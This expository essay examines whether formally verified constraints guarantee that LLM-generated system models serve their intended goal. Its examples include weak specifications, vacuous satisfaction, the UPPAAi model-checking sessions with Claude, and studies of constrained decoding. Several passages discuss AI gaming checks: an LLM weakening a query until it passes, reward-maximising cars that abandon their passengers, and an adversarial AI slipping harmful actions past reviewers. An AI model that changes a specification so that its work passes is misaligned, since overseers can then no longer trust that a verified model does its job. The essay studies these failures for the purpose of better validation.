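# Whether Formally Checked Constraints Make LLM-Generated System Models Serve the Intended Goal

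## What a formal check proves about a system model

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to establish that a program or design meets a precisely stated requirement. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone tried, a proof covers every input, but only with respect to the requirement as written. Suppose someone wants a function that sorts lists of numbers, and requires only that the output always be in non-decreasing order. A function that always returns the empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no elements out of order, so a proof tool will correctly accept it.

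The missing condition is that the output contain exactly the elements of the input, each as many times as before. *Specifications in Practice*, a set of course notes for the proof language Lean, defines a correct sorting function $f$ on lists of natural numbers by both conditions at once:

$$\forall xs:\ \mathrm{Sorted}(f(xs)) \wedge \mathrm{Perm}(f(xs), xs)$$

Few specialists would specify sorting incorrectly, but mistakes are more likely on less familiar tasks. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for a function that returns the elements two arrays share. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and no element to occur twice in the result. Expert reviewers had rated the specification strong, but an empty list satisfies it because it doesn't require the function to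 return any of the shared elements. It should have required an element to be in the result if and only if it occurs in both arrays.

Large language models (LLMs) now write programs, controllers and protocols, and often the formal requirements as well. Whether a passed check shows that the result does its job depends on which two things the check compares.

### Models, constraints and verifiers

A *system model* is a precise, machine-readable description of how a system behaves. Examples include programs, circuit designs, plans and networks of communicating state machines. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguishes two uses of models. Scientists make a model to match an existing system, while engineers often write the model first, as a design, and then build the system to match it. A system built exactly to its design can still fail its goal. When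 a model misrepresents an existing system, a proof about the model may not hold for that system. Many models serve both uses. For example, a model of a storm-water pond with an automatic outlet describes the rain and the water, and also specifies the design of the controller.

A *constraint set* (or specification) $C$ is the collection of formal statements that a model must satisfy to be accepted. The *objective* $J$ is what the designers want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *verifier* is a program that determines whether a model $M$ satisfies $C$, written $M \models C$. This check does not involve $J$. A constraint set is *aligned* with $J$ if every model that satisfies it also serves $J$ well enough, which a verifier cannot establish by checking a single model.

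*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) defines the relation between an ordinary program and its specification. A specification is a pair $(P, Q)$, where the precondition $P$ picks out the valid inputs and the postcondition $Q$ relates inputs to outputs. The program $M$ satisfies it when $Q(x, M(x))$ holds for every $x$ with $P(x)$. The verifier therefore accepts any output that $Q$ permits. One of the paper's examples is a function that should compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. The function's postcondition requires only that the answer be non-negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also verifies.

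Silva and colleagues call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input. By that definition, 3,323 of the 3,910 verified Dafny methods in their dataset have weak specifications. A weak specification can still be correct, because some problems have several right answers. A request for any shortest route between two towns may be one of these, and a good specification should allow every such route. The ladder example has only one right answer, but its specification allows every non-negative number.

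A *model checker*, one kind of verifier, treats the model as a set of states with steps between them and searches every reachable state for a violation of the property. If it finds one, it can return the path that leads there, called a *counterexample*. Some model checkers search only to a fixed depth. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026), which deals with circuits, notes that finding no violation within $k$ clock cycles does not rule out a later one. To cover all depths, the paper adds an inductive argument, with a base case and a step that carries the property forward from one stretch of cycles to the next.

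A *constraint solver* takes a list of logical conditions on some unknowns and either finds values that satisfy them all or establishes that there are none. To verify a property, an engineer has the solver search for values that satisfy every assumption but violate the property. If no such values exist, the property holds. The solver uses only the conditions it receives. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives a small scheduling example in which an LLM has to encode the search for a day when three people can meet. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex only on Tuesday or Thursday. The LLM's first encoding stated that each person is free on at least one of their two days but did not rule out the other days. Wednesday therefore satisfied every constraint, although neither David nor Alex can come then.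 A correction step added the exclusions, which left only Tuesday.

A *proof checker*, such as the core of Lean, confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules. A person or an LLM supplies the proof, so the checker does not need to search for anything.

The properties are mostly of two kinds. A *safety* property states that something bad never happens, for example that no two trains ever occupy the same stretch of track. A *liveness* property states that something good eventually happens, such as every waiting train getting through. A finite path is enough to refute a safety property, but refuting a liveness property takes a run in which the good thing never happens, which may mean a path leading into a loop. The distinction matters here because a system can often satisfy a safety property by doing nothing, as when trains avoid collisions by never leaving the depot.

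*UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) includes a check of Fischer's protocol, a scheme by which several processes share a resource one at a time. For six processes, the model checker confirmed that no two ever hold the resource together and that the system never gets stuck. But it refuted the liveness property that a process which requests the resource eventually gets it. In the first counterexample, the process whose turn had come simply idled. After changes that forced processes to move when they could, a 15-step counterexample remained. It showed real starvation, a loop in which one process keeps requesting the resource and never gets it.

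### The loop from request to accepted model

In a common arrangement for using an LLM with a verifier, a user describes in ordinary language what they want, and the LLM writes a system model and formal properties for it. The verifier checks the model against the properties and returns a counterexample if the check fails. The LLM then revises and the verifier checks again, until the check passes and the user accepts the result.

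UPPAAi, which appeared in October 2026, is an example. It extends UPPAAL, a long-established model checker for systems where timing matters, so that an LLM can edit the model, write the properties (called queries in UPPAAL) and run the checks in conversation with a user. The LLM proposes and explains, but only UPPAAL's result counts as verification. Dolog and colleagues tried it on seven cases with Anthropic's Claude as the LLM.

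One case was a conveyor belt, in the style of a LEGO sorting machine, that should push black boxes off and carry red ones to the end. Boxes start at least 10 time units apart. A sensor detects a black box 9 units into its journey and starts a timer. When the timer reaches 75, a piston fires to push the box off, but it can catch a box only between 81 and 90 units into its journey. The user already had a model of this system and asked whether it sorts every box correctly.

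Claude expressed the question as a formal property, and UPPAAL refuted it by showing that a black box could reach the end. Claude then narrowed down the fault with further queries rather than by reading the counterexample path. These showed that the first black box could not reach the end before the second had started, but could in a run where the piston removed the second. The controller had only one timer, so when a second black box followed $d$ units behind the first, its arrival at the sensor reset the timer. The piston then fired when the first box was $9 + d + 75 = 84 + d$ units along. Since $d$ was at least 10, the first box was at least 94 units along by then and had already passed the piston.

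The repair gave each black box its own timer, after which the properties held. Claude then deliberately restored the single timer, and UPPAAL reported violations again, so the properties could at least fail. The largest version, with eight timers, eight black boxes and three red ones, also passed. The session took 17 minutes and four prompts. Claude argued that eight timers are always enough, based on how many boxes fit on the belt. Dolog and colleagues accept this argument but say it is not a proof.

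UPPAAL finally proved that whenever the system has come to rest, every black box is off the belt and every red box is at the end. This safety property is weaker than "every box eventually gets sorted", which fails because the model permits idling where the real machine presumably would not. Substituting the weaker property seems reasonable, but a belt that never came to rest would satisfy it without sorting a single box. It therefore matters that UPPAAL also confirmed, in the variants it checked for this, that the intended final state can be reached.

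The same cycle appears in many other systems. *Event-B Agent* (2026) describes one that searches for violations within set bounds, passes any counterexample to an LLM to repair the model, and then attempts a proof, since the bounded search can miss violations outside those bounds. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, reviewed 34 articles and found some form of iteration or repair in twelve.

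A counterexample shows that $M$ and $C$ disagree, but not which of them is wrong. An LLM can make a failed check pass by fixing the design or correcting a wrong property. It can also weaken a correct property or change the description of the environment to exclude the failing case. The verifier reports success after any of these changes. Dolog and colleagues note that in earlier work on generating verified programs, someone else fixed the specification in advance and the machine could change only the program. Here the LLM writes both $M$ and $C$. They warn that it may build the wrong abstraction, state a vacuous property, or "weaken a query until it passes".

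One of their safeguards is that the user can inspect, edit and undo what the LLM has done. They also propose trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken version of the model, as the sorting property did when Claude restored the single timer. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) describes a loop for circuit designs that includes a similar test, because LLM-written properties "can pass for the wrong reason". This test catches properties that no fault would violate, but a property that catches one fault may still miss another.

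Newcomb and Ochoa found that LLMs did well on syntax but struggled with semantics, so a model could compile, pass its check and give developers false confidence. However, most of the studies under review used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and only one used GPT-5, so the finding is a poor guide to the LLMs of late 2026. Dolog and colleagues judged Claude's models and queries to be of the highest quality, but based this on one session per case. Better LLMs should make fewer semantic errors, but $M \models C$ will still mean only that the model satisfies the constraints.

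### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished *verification*, which is checking that the model meets the specification, from *validation*, which is checking that the specification is the right one. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) complain that practitioners of formal methods concentrate on verification and neglect validation. They also explain that nobody can fully automate validation, because it spans the formal and the informal and needs the judgement of the people whose requirement is being specified. Lahiri makes the same point about specifications for code, where the user is the only final authority on correctness.

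A specification can be wrong because it allows too much, forbids too much, or both. Cunha and Macedo give the example of the rule "only students can be enrolled in courses" and a plausible but wrong formalisation of it, that every student is enrolled in some course. This formula lets a professor who is not a student enrol, and it forbids a student from taking no courses this term. Swapping the two halves of the implication gives the intended rule, that anyone enrolled in a course is a student. Both formulas are well formed, and a verifier can check a model against either.

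Sometimes a formula correctly expresses what its author meant but omits another requirement that matters. In the storm-water case, the user of UPPAAi wanted a controller that kept the pond between 1.0 and 2.5 metres deep, without overflow and with the average level as high as possible. UPPAAL estimated the results from 1,000 simulated runs of 24 hours each. In the version with the larger outlet, a controller that set the outlet at random overflowed in at most 5% of runs, about as rarely as the controller that Claude had UPPAAL learn, which overflowed in 5.5% (±3.9 points). But the water averaged only 0.22 metres deep under the random controller, compared with 1.32 metres under the learned one. Dolog and colleagues call the random controller's result "safe by being empty". If the user had asked only for a low risk of overflow, the nearly empty pond would have met the requirement.

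### Where a verified result can still fail

A system can pass a valid check and still not do what was intended, because the specification was wrong or the proof assumed something false about the world. A result can also be invalid because the verifier, or something else the proof takes for granted, has a fault. The *trusted computing base* is the usual name for everything that a proof needs to be correct but does not prove correct.

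In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for failures of all these kinds. They examined three research systems that run across several machines and come with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, although they searched for more than eight months and looked there specifically. Two bugs were in specifications, three were in verification tools, and the other eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

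The specification of one system, IronFleet, did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The program filtered out duplicate requests, but Silva and colleagues recount that Fonseca's team could switch the filter off with a small patch and the program still verified. The bugs in the connecting layer came from false assumptions. One server, for instance, assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of it arrived. The proportions should not be given too much weight, because the study covered only three research prototypes and excluded bugs in operating systems, hardware and the verifiers' own cores. It is more telling that the study found no bugs in the protocols, and that the bugs it did find were outside what the proofs covered.

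A model's assumptions can determine the verdict even when there is no programming error. In another UPPAAi case, the user wanted to know whether a network schedule would still meet its deadlines if the clocks on different machines were slightly off. When each machine had a constant clock offset in the model, the schedule tolerated errors of up to two time units. When the timing of every event varied independently instead, UPPAAL reported missed deadlines even with perfect clocks. The schedule was the same in both models, and choosing between them requires knowing how the real clocks behave.

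Verifiers can also fail. In the notes to its 28 July release, Lean (2026) disclosed a bug in its kernel, the core that decides whether a proof is valid. A malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. An independent checker called nanoda did not share the bug but had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. Developers can fix such bugs, and running several independent checkers makes them harder to exploit. Extra checkers would not help with the sorting function that returns an empty list, because they would all be correct to accept it. The subject here is therefore the specification and the assumptions about the world, with the verifier taken to be sound.

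## When a constraint set is aligned with an objective

Whether a constraint set is good enough depends on how well the models that pass it do their job, so an exact definition needs a score. Let $J(M)$ be a number that measures how well model $M$ does what its designers want, and let $\tau$ be the lowest score they would accept. The constraint set $C$ is aligned with $J$ at level $\tau$ if

$$\text{for every model } M:\quad M \models C \;\Rightarrow\; J(M) \ge \tau$$

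Alignment depends on every model that could satisfy $C$, including ones nobody has written yet. The model at hand may be excellent even if $C$ is not aligned, because $C$ would also admit a bad one.

The *guarantee level* of $C$ is the lowest score among the models it admits:

$$g(C) = \inf\,\{\,J(M) : M \models C\,\}$$

The infimum (inf) is usually the score of the worst admitted model. $C$ is aligned at level $\tau$ exactly when $g(C) \ge \tau$. If we know only that a model passed the check, $g(C)$ is the highest score we can guarantee for it.

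Adding a constraint never lowers the guarantee level as long as some model still satisfies all the constraints. Every model that satisfies the longer list also satisfies the shorter one, so the worst admitted model can't get worse. But the new constraint may exclude good models, or even all models. If no models remain, the definition holds trivially because there is no admitted model to violate it, so alignment is only useful if $C$ is satisfiable. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes this risk in synthesis, where a program builds a system automatically from a logical specification, and designers who over-specify may find that no implementation exists.

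A constraint set is *sufficient* if everything it admits is good, and *necessary* if it admits everything good. A set is aligned if it is sufficient. Many papers use "sound" and "complete" instead, but inconsistently. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it doesn't reject valid implementations and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. In work on constrained code generation, the two meanings are swapped.

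### A junction with two roads

An invented example shows how the guarantee level changes as constraints are added. Roads A and B cross at a junction with traffic lights. Each road receives 600 vehicles per hour, and its queue moves off at 1,800 vehicles per hour while its light is green. That rate is close to the common nominal value of 1,900 per lane in the University of Idaho's *Saturation Flow Rate and Capacity*. Both lights stay red for exactly 5 seconds at each switch. Each model is a signal plan that either repeats a fixed cycle, with $a$ seconds of green for road A and $b$ for road B (both whole numbers), or leaves one or both roads on red permanently.

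The full cycle lasts $a + b + 10$ seconds. A road's capacity is the green share of the cycle times the rate on continuous green, and it can't serve more vehicles than arrive. The objective, vehicles served per hour in the long run, is therefore

$$J(a,b) = \min\!\left(600,\ \frac{1800\,a}{a+b+10}\right) + \min\!\left(600,\ \frac{1800\,b}{a+b+10}\right)$$

and the highest possible score is 1,200. (The formula ignores the second or two that drivers take to start moving.)

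The obvious first constraint, C1, is that the two roads never have a green light at the same time. A plan that keeps both lights red forever satisfies C1 but lets no traffic through, so the guarantee level is 0.

C2 requires each road to turn green again and again, so the worst plan now uses one-second greens. Its cycle lasts 12 seconds, and nobody moves for 10 of them. Each road serves 1,800 × 1/12 = 150 vehicles an hour, for a total of 300. No other plan does worse. While neither road keeps up with its arrivals, $J = 1800(a+b)/(a+b+10)$, which is lowest when both greens are as short as possible. Once one road keeps up, $J$ is above 600. This worst plan exists because the all-red gap is fixed. If plans could lengthen the gap without limit, C1 and C2 would admit plans that served arbitrarily few vehicles, though never zero. The definition uses an infimum because there would then be no worst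 plan, but the guarantee level would still be 0.

C3 forbids any red longer than 60 seconds. A road's red lasts as long as the other road's green plus 10 seconds, so no green can exceed 50 seconds. This leaves 2,500 plans, including some with one-second greens, and the guarantee level stays at 300.

C4 requires every green to last at least 20 seconds, which leaves 961 plans. The worst plan gives one road 20 seconds and the other 50. In an 80-second cycle, the first road can serve only 1,800 × 20/80 = 450 vehicles an hour. The second serves all 600 of its vehicles, so the total is 1,050 an hour. C1–C4 together are therefore aligned at $\tau = 1{,}000$ but not at $\tau = 1{,}100$.

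| Constraints | Worst admitted plan | Guarantee level | Newly excluded plans that serve all 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Red forever | 0 | None |
| C1, C2 | Greens of 1 second | 300 | None |
| C1–C3 | Greens of 1 second | 300 | Greens of one hour, for example |
| C1–C4 | Greens of 20 and 50 seconds | 1,050 | Greens of 15 seconds, for example |

C4 raises the guarantee but also rejects some plans that serve every vehicle. One such plan has 15-second greens and a 40-second cycle, so each road could serve 675 vehicles an hour. Of the 2,500 plans that C1–C3 allow, 841 serve all 1,200 vehicles, and C4 excludes 100 of those. Raising the minimum green to 51 seconds would exclude every plan, because the other road's red would then last 61 seconds.

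Greens of one hour also serve all 1,200 vehicles, because each road needs only a third of the cycle and gets nearly half. But a driver who arrives just after the light turns red waits an hour. This plan still gets the maximum score because $J$ counts vehicles served and does not include waiting time. That omission makes C3 a sensible rule, although it would be useless judged by $J$ alone, since it excluded plans that serve everyone and did not raise the guarantee. Excluding a high-scoring model is a mistake only if the score covers everything that matters, so C4 may be defensible too. Greens of 10 seconds also get the maximum score, but they may not give pedestrians enough time to cross.

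### The same definition for learned behaviour

Researchers on reinforcement learning have written down definitions of the same form. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by trying to maximise a numerical reward. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, assume a function $R_a$ that looks at a sequence of events and returns 1 if it is in line with human interests and 0 if it is not. They call a reward $R$ an $(\epsilon, \delta)$-aligned objective if every policy whose expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum produces acceptable sequences with probability at least $1-\delta$:

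$$\text{for every } \pi:\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \ge \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; P_\pi[R_a = 1] \ge 1 - \delta$$

This is the definition of an aligned constraint set where the constraint is that the policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best reward, $J$ is the probability of an acceptable sequence, and $\tau$ is $1-\delta$. Reducing $\epsilon$ admits fewer policies, so it acts like an extra constraint and can't lower the guarantee. It may not raise the guarantee either, because the policies with the highest reward can be the bad ones. In one of the paper's examples, the designers of self-driving cars reward the absence of accidents, smooth driving, and speeds close to the legal limit, but not carrying people. One day all the cars stop, the confused passengers step out, and the cars lock their doors and drive off empty at exactly the legal speed.

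Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think this definition is too broad. If well-designed robotic cars put professional drivers out of work and social unrest followed, $R_a$ would be 0 and the reward would count as misaligned, although any labour-saving technology can have such effects. They propose a narrower definition that judges a policy by what happens inside a simulator. Anyone who defines $J$ for a constraint set has to make a similar choice about which consequences to score. For example, a junction plan that serves every vehicle might also attract more traffic to the town, and the designers have to decide whether $J$ should count that.

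*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) gives another definition of this form. A robot that maximises its own reward $R'$ is aligned with a person whose reward is $R$ when every policy that is optimal under $R'$ is also optimal under $R$, written $\mathrm{OPT}(R') \subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R)$. Confirming that the person's preferred policy is optimal for the robot isn't enough, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and a robot with that reward could do anything. Similarly, an empty constraint set admits every model, good or bad. Confirming that known good models pass is therefore evidence that the constraints are necessary, but not that they are sufficient.

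### The worst admitted model and the typical one

Alignment is a demand on the worst admitted model, and a generator will often do much better than that. If a program picked one of the 961 plans that satisfy C1–C4 at random, it would have a 77% chance of serving everyone, and the average plan would serve about 1,187 vehicles an hour. Designers might be content with the weaker demand that the typical generated model does well:

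$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim G}\,[\,J(M) \mid M \models C\,] \ge \tau$$

Here $G$ is whatever generates the models, such as an LLM with a particular prompt. The worst-case demand implies this one, since the average of numbers that are all at least $\tau$ is at least $\tau$. The reverse doesn't hold. The weaker demand depends on $G$, so evidence for it may not carry over if the LLM or the prompt changes.

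The appropriate demand depends on how the generator arrives at its models. *worst case thinking in ai alignment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes two reasons to expect the worst that people often confuse. The first is that something is optimising against you. If an AI system with bad aims proposes actions and ten smart people look for hidden problems, it will probably find a harmful action that they miss, even if only a small fraction of the possible actions are harmful. The second is that most of the available options happen to be bad. If nothing is searching for the bad options, the proportion matters, and there is an even chance of a good result when half the options are good.

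An LLM that has understood a request for a traffic plan is unlikely to propose one-second green lights, even if the constraints allow them, so the average over its usual output is a reasonable guide. The average is a worse guide when training or repeated repair selects for passing the check, because this may favour whatever passes most easily. The guarantee level is safer to use in that case.

"Worst case" can also refer to the worst environment for a single model, as distinct from the worst model. In *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013) construct controllers that meet a strict threshold however the environment behaves, and that also have a higher expected performance in an environment with known probabilities. $J(M)$ can include either requirement or both. The guarantee level is then the worst value of $J(M)$ over the models.

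Adding a constraint can't lower the guarantee level, but it can lower the average. The simplest way this happens is that the constraint excludes more good models than bad ones. The constraint can also push the generator towards models it is bad at writing.

### Constraints that made generated code worse

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for *constrained decoding*, in which a filter checks each token (a small piece of text) as the LLM generates it. The filter rejects any token after which it finds no way to complete a permitted program, and the LLM then has to continue with a less likely one.

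Their analysis uses three sets of programs: $L_M$, those the LLM is reasonably likely to write; $L_T$, those that are valid in the target programming language; and $L_C$, those that the constraints admit. They define alignment as the overlap of all three,

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{|L_M \cap L_C \cap L_T|}{|L_M \cup L_C \cup L_T|}$$

which is 1 if the sets coincide and 0 if no program belongs to all of them. This is a different notion from an aligned constraint set. It is a matter of degree, it includes the habits of the LLM, and it falls when the constraints reject valid programs as well as when they admit invalid ones. "Valid" also means only that the program compiles, that is, that it obeys the language's rules of grammar and types. Whether the program does its job is a separate measurement, which the paper calls functional correctness: the share of programs that pass all the unit tests for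 the task.

The main experiment used TypeScript, a programming language that checks types, such as whether a value is a number or a piece of text. The filter enforced grammar and types, so passing it was close to sufficient for a program to be valid. Passing was not necessary, because the filter did not support some features of the language. Biagiola and colleagues had six open-weight LLMs write programs for 159 short tasks from the HumanEval benchmark, with and without the filter. They repeated this ten times at each of three randomness settings, and also ran two of the LLMs on a second benchmark, MBPP.

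The unconstrained LLMs scored higher on functional correctness in every configuration, although the difference was not statistically significant in two of them. At the lowest randomness, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval tasks without the filter and 72.3% with it. On MBPP, its score fell from 79.5% to 70.1%. The smallest LLM, Gemma-2-2B, fell from 35.7% to 32.0% on HumanEval. Some of the loss came from programs whose generation ran out of time or tokens. Among the finished programs, only 0.69% of the constrained ones were invalid.

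On a task to count the even and odd palindromes up to $n$, the filter led an LLM to write a program that compiled but gave wrong answers. Without the filter, the LLM wrote a loop that called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined that function further down. This is legal TypeScript, but the filter did not allow calls to functions defined later in the file. With the filter, the LLM wrote "is", the filter blocked "isPalindrome", and the LLM completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number. It then wrote a helper function that the program never called. The filter's type check would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without the filter.

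An earlier study had found the opposite. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) introduced this kind of filter and reported that it improved first-attempt success by an average of 3.5% on programs written from a description. Qwen2.5 32B rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. The results probably differ because of how that experiment applied the filter. Because the filter didn't cover the whole language, the researchers kept every unconstrained program that compiled and regenerated only the others under constraints. The filter therefore could not spoil a program that was already valid. This simulates a filter that accepts every valid program, whereas Biagiola and colleagues tested the filter as it was.

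If that explanation is right, a filter that admits every valid program should help. Biagiola and colleagues tested this with TOML, a simple configuration file format for which they could write a complete grammar. Using this grammar as the filter raised the share of Gemma-2-2B's files that exactly matched the reference solution from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen-2.5-32B gained one percentage point. Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B, which made few grammar mistakes even without the filter, stayed at 62.5%.

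They then made a single change, disallowing the optional space before an equals sign. The space has no effect on what a file means, so every excluded file had an admitted equivalent. Yet the 80B model fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, and about 97% of its attempts ran out of time or tokens. Gemma-2-2B fell from 48.1% to 28.6%, while Qwen-2.5-32B lost less than two points. Forbidding comments, or a shorthand for nested entries, harmed none of the three. The collapse depended on what each LLM usually writes, so it would be hard to predict from the admitted set alone.

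Further training (fine-tuning) on whether a program passed the filter's type check recovered some of the loss. Qwen-2.5-32B's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%. But Gemma-2-2B's unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%, which Biagiola and colleagues attribute to training that rewarded programs with correct types even when they did the wrong thing.

The exact losses may not carry over to a loop in which a verifier checks finished designs. These LLMs are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and filtering token by token is harsher than checking a finished design because the LLM can't go back and reorganise what it has written. But the same kind of rule would still reject good designs in that loop, and each rejection would make the LLM revise a design that had nothing wrong with it.

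### Stating the objective as a constraint

If the designers can write $J$ as a formula, they can use "$J(M) \ge \tau$" as a constraint. Every admitted model then reaches $\tau$ by definition. At the junction, "serve all 1,200 vehicles" means that each road must have a green light for at least a third of the cycle, because 600 is a third of 1,800. This rule accepts the 15-second greens that C4 rejected, and rejects the plan with 20 and 50 seconds. Together with C3, it admits exactly the 841 plans that serve everyone without a red of more than a minute. On its own, it also admits hour-long greens, so $J$ can still fail to capture what people want.

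Simpler constraints can still be useful when $J$ is formal, because they may be easier to check or to build into a design. Designers can then prove that the constraints are aligned by having a solver show that no model satisfies $C$ and scores below $\tau$. For C1–C4 and $\tau = 1{,}000$, a search through all 961 plans finds no such model. For $\tau = 1{,}100$, it finds counterexamples, including the plan with 20 and 50 seconds. Real systems have far more possible models, so the search may be impractical, but a verifier could in principle settle the question.

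Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, argue for stating the objective as a quantity. Their example is an arbiter, a circuit that grants several clients access to a shared resource. A natural specification says that every request eventually gets a grant and that no two clients hold grants at the same time. An arbiter that hands out grants in rotation, whether or not anyone has asked, satisfies this. The designers could forbid a second grant before a new request, but Bloem and colleagues object that such rules are easy to forget and difficult to get right, often leave no possible implementation, and restrict the design unnecessarily. They prefer to specify that the arbiter should give as few unnecessary grants as possible, and have an algorithm find the best arbiter. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) agrees that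 adding rules becomes tedious and error-prone in complicated cases. A specification should ideally describe what a system does, not how, and anyone who has to specify the exact behaviour for every situation might as well build the system directly.

The arbiter example also shows that the wording of the score affects which machine ranks highest. Bloem and colleagues compare three machines that all answer each request within two steps. One grants constantly, one grants immediately and only on request, and one delays its answer when it can. They score each machine on its worst-case input. If the score penalizes every grant, the three machines score 0, 0 and ½, so the one that delays wins. If it penalizes only unnecessary grants, they score 0, 1 and 1, so the prompt machine ties for first place. Penalizing every grant has a more extreme effect when the only hard requirement is that each request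 eventually gets a grant. A machine that grants once every $k$ steps then scores $1 - 1/k$, so a longer wait always scores higher. This formula might have looked reasonable to its author, but it has the same flaw as the one that led to the hour-long green light.

Often, however, nobody can write $J$ down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that almost any reward becomes aligned if one subtracts a large enough penalty whenever $R_a$ is 0. But people usually have only an intuitive idea of $R_a$ and can't easily express it as a program. Councilman, Fu and colleagues describe the same difficulty for code in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025). They treat a user's intent as the set of all programs the user would accept, and note that there is no direct way to test whether a program belongs to it. A request such as "create a file at /some/path"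 leaves out the contents, owner and permissions, although the user may care about all of them. They therefore expect even a good formal specification of a request to admit some programs the user would reject, along with all those the user would accept, so meeting it is necessary but not sufficient. Their system for Ansible, a language for configuring computers, is designed to identify the choices a program made beyond the specification so that the user can confirm them.

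Without a formal $J$, a solver has no objective to use in its search, and nobody can prove that $C$ implies $J(M) \ge \tau$. People can only collect evidence for this implication, for instance by judging examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate how many examples are enough for a single policy. If a person examines at least $\ln(1/\nu)/\delta$ randomly sampled runs and finds them all acceptable, then with confidence $1-\nu$ the policy behaves acceptably with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs are bad, this takes 300 runs.

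The result assumes that the person can recognise a bad run. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns to make people happy by gradually making them less intelligent, which an observer might never notice. The same calculation works for models in place of runs. If people approve all of 300 randomly chosen LLM-written models that passed $C$, they can be fairly confident that at most 1% of such models are bad. This supports the claim about the typical model but puts no lower bound on $g(C)$, because the worst admitted model may be one that this LLM almost never writes.

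Most projects formalise part of the objective and leave the rest to judgement, either by testing the specification against examples or by adding checkable proxies for what they can't define. A badly stated $J$ seems the easier of the two risks to manage because people can read and dispute a short formula, though they still have to notice what is missing. For example, a solver could prove that a plan for the junction serves all 1,200 vehicles, but only someone who thought about the drivers would object to the hour-long wait.

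## Ways to satisfy a specification without doing the job

A design can satisfy many specifications without doing anything useful, such as a traffic plan that keeps both lights red forever. This can happen without any training or intent to cheat, because it follows from how logical statements work.

### Empty success in formulas and contracts

The statement "if P then Q" is false only when P holds and Q doesn't. A typical requirement for a system that answers requests is

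$$\mathbf{G}(\mathit{req} \to \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{grant})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later moment". If no request ever arrives, the formula holds whether or not the system can grant anything. A modeller who forgets to connect the request signal will therefore see the check pass. This is *vacuous satisfaction*. *LASA* (2025), which deals with LLM-written security properties for computer chips, uses the standard definition: a model $M$ satisfies $\varphi$ vacuously if $M \models \varphi$ and some part of $\varphi$ has no effect on the result. Here that part is *grant*, since the formula would still hold with anything else in its place.

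A program's postcondition can be too weak to determine its behaviour, as with the ladder function that always returns 0. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives the example of a Dafny method for binary search, which should find the position of a value in a sorted list but has no postcondition. By default, Dafny still proves that the method never reads outside the list, but the method would verify even if its two return statements returned any other number.

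The precondition can also be so strong that no real input meets it. Suppose a greenhouse controller has a function that takes the temperature in kelvin, but its author is thinking in Celsius and writes `requires temp < 100`. A greenhouse at 20 °C is at 293 kelvin, so the contract doesn't constrain what the function does in any real greenhouse. The function could keep the heater on all summer and still pass verification. A solver can detect a precondition that no value satisfies, but here it would find that 50 works and report no problem. Testing the precondition on recorded temperatures would expose the mistake, and so would verifying the code that calls the function, because the verifier has to prove that the precondition holds at each call.

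Contradictory assumptions make it possible to prove any claim. They never all hold, so a solver can't find a case that satisfies them and violates the claim. In another example from Tomb and Joshi, a programmer has written the contract of a search function but not its body, so Dafny assumes the contract holds. The contract requires the function to return a position strictly between two given positions, at which the wanted value occurs. A caller then searches the list [42, 43] for 47 between positions 0 and 1. No position can satisfy the contract, because no whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the list doesn't contain 47. Dafny still proves that the element at the returned position is 45, and by default it gives no warning.

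### Changing the formula or the design

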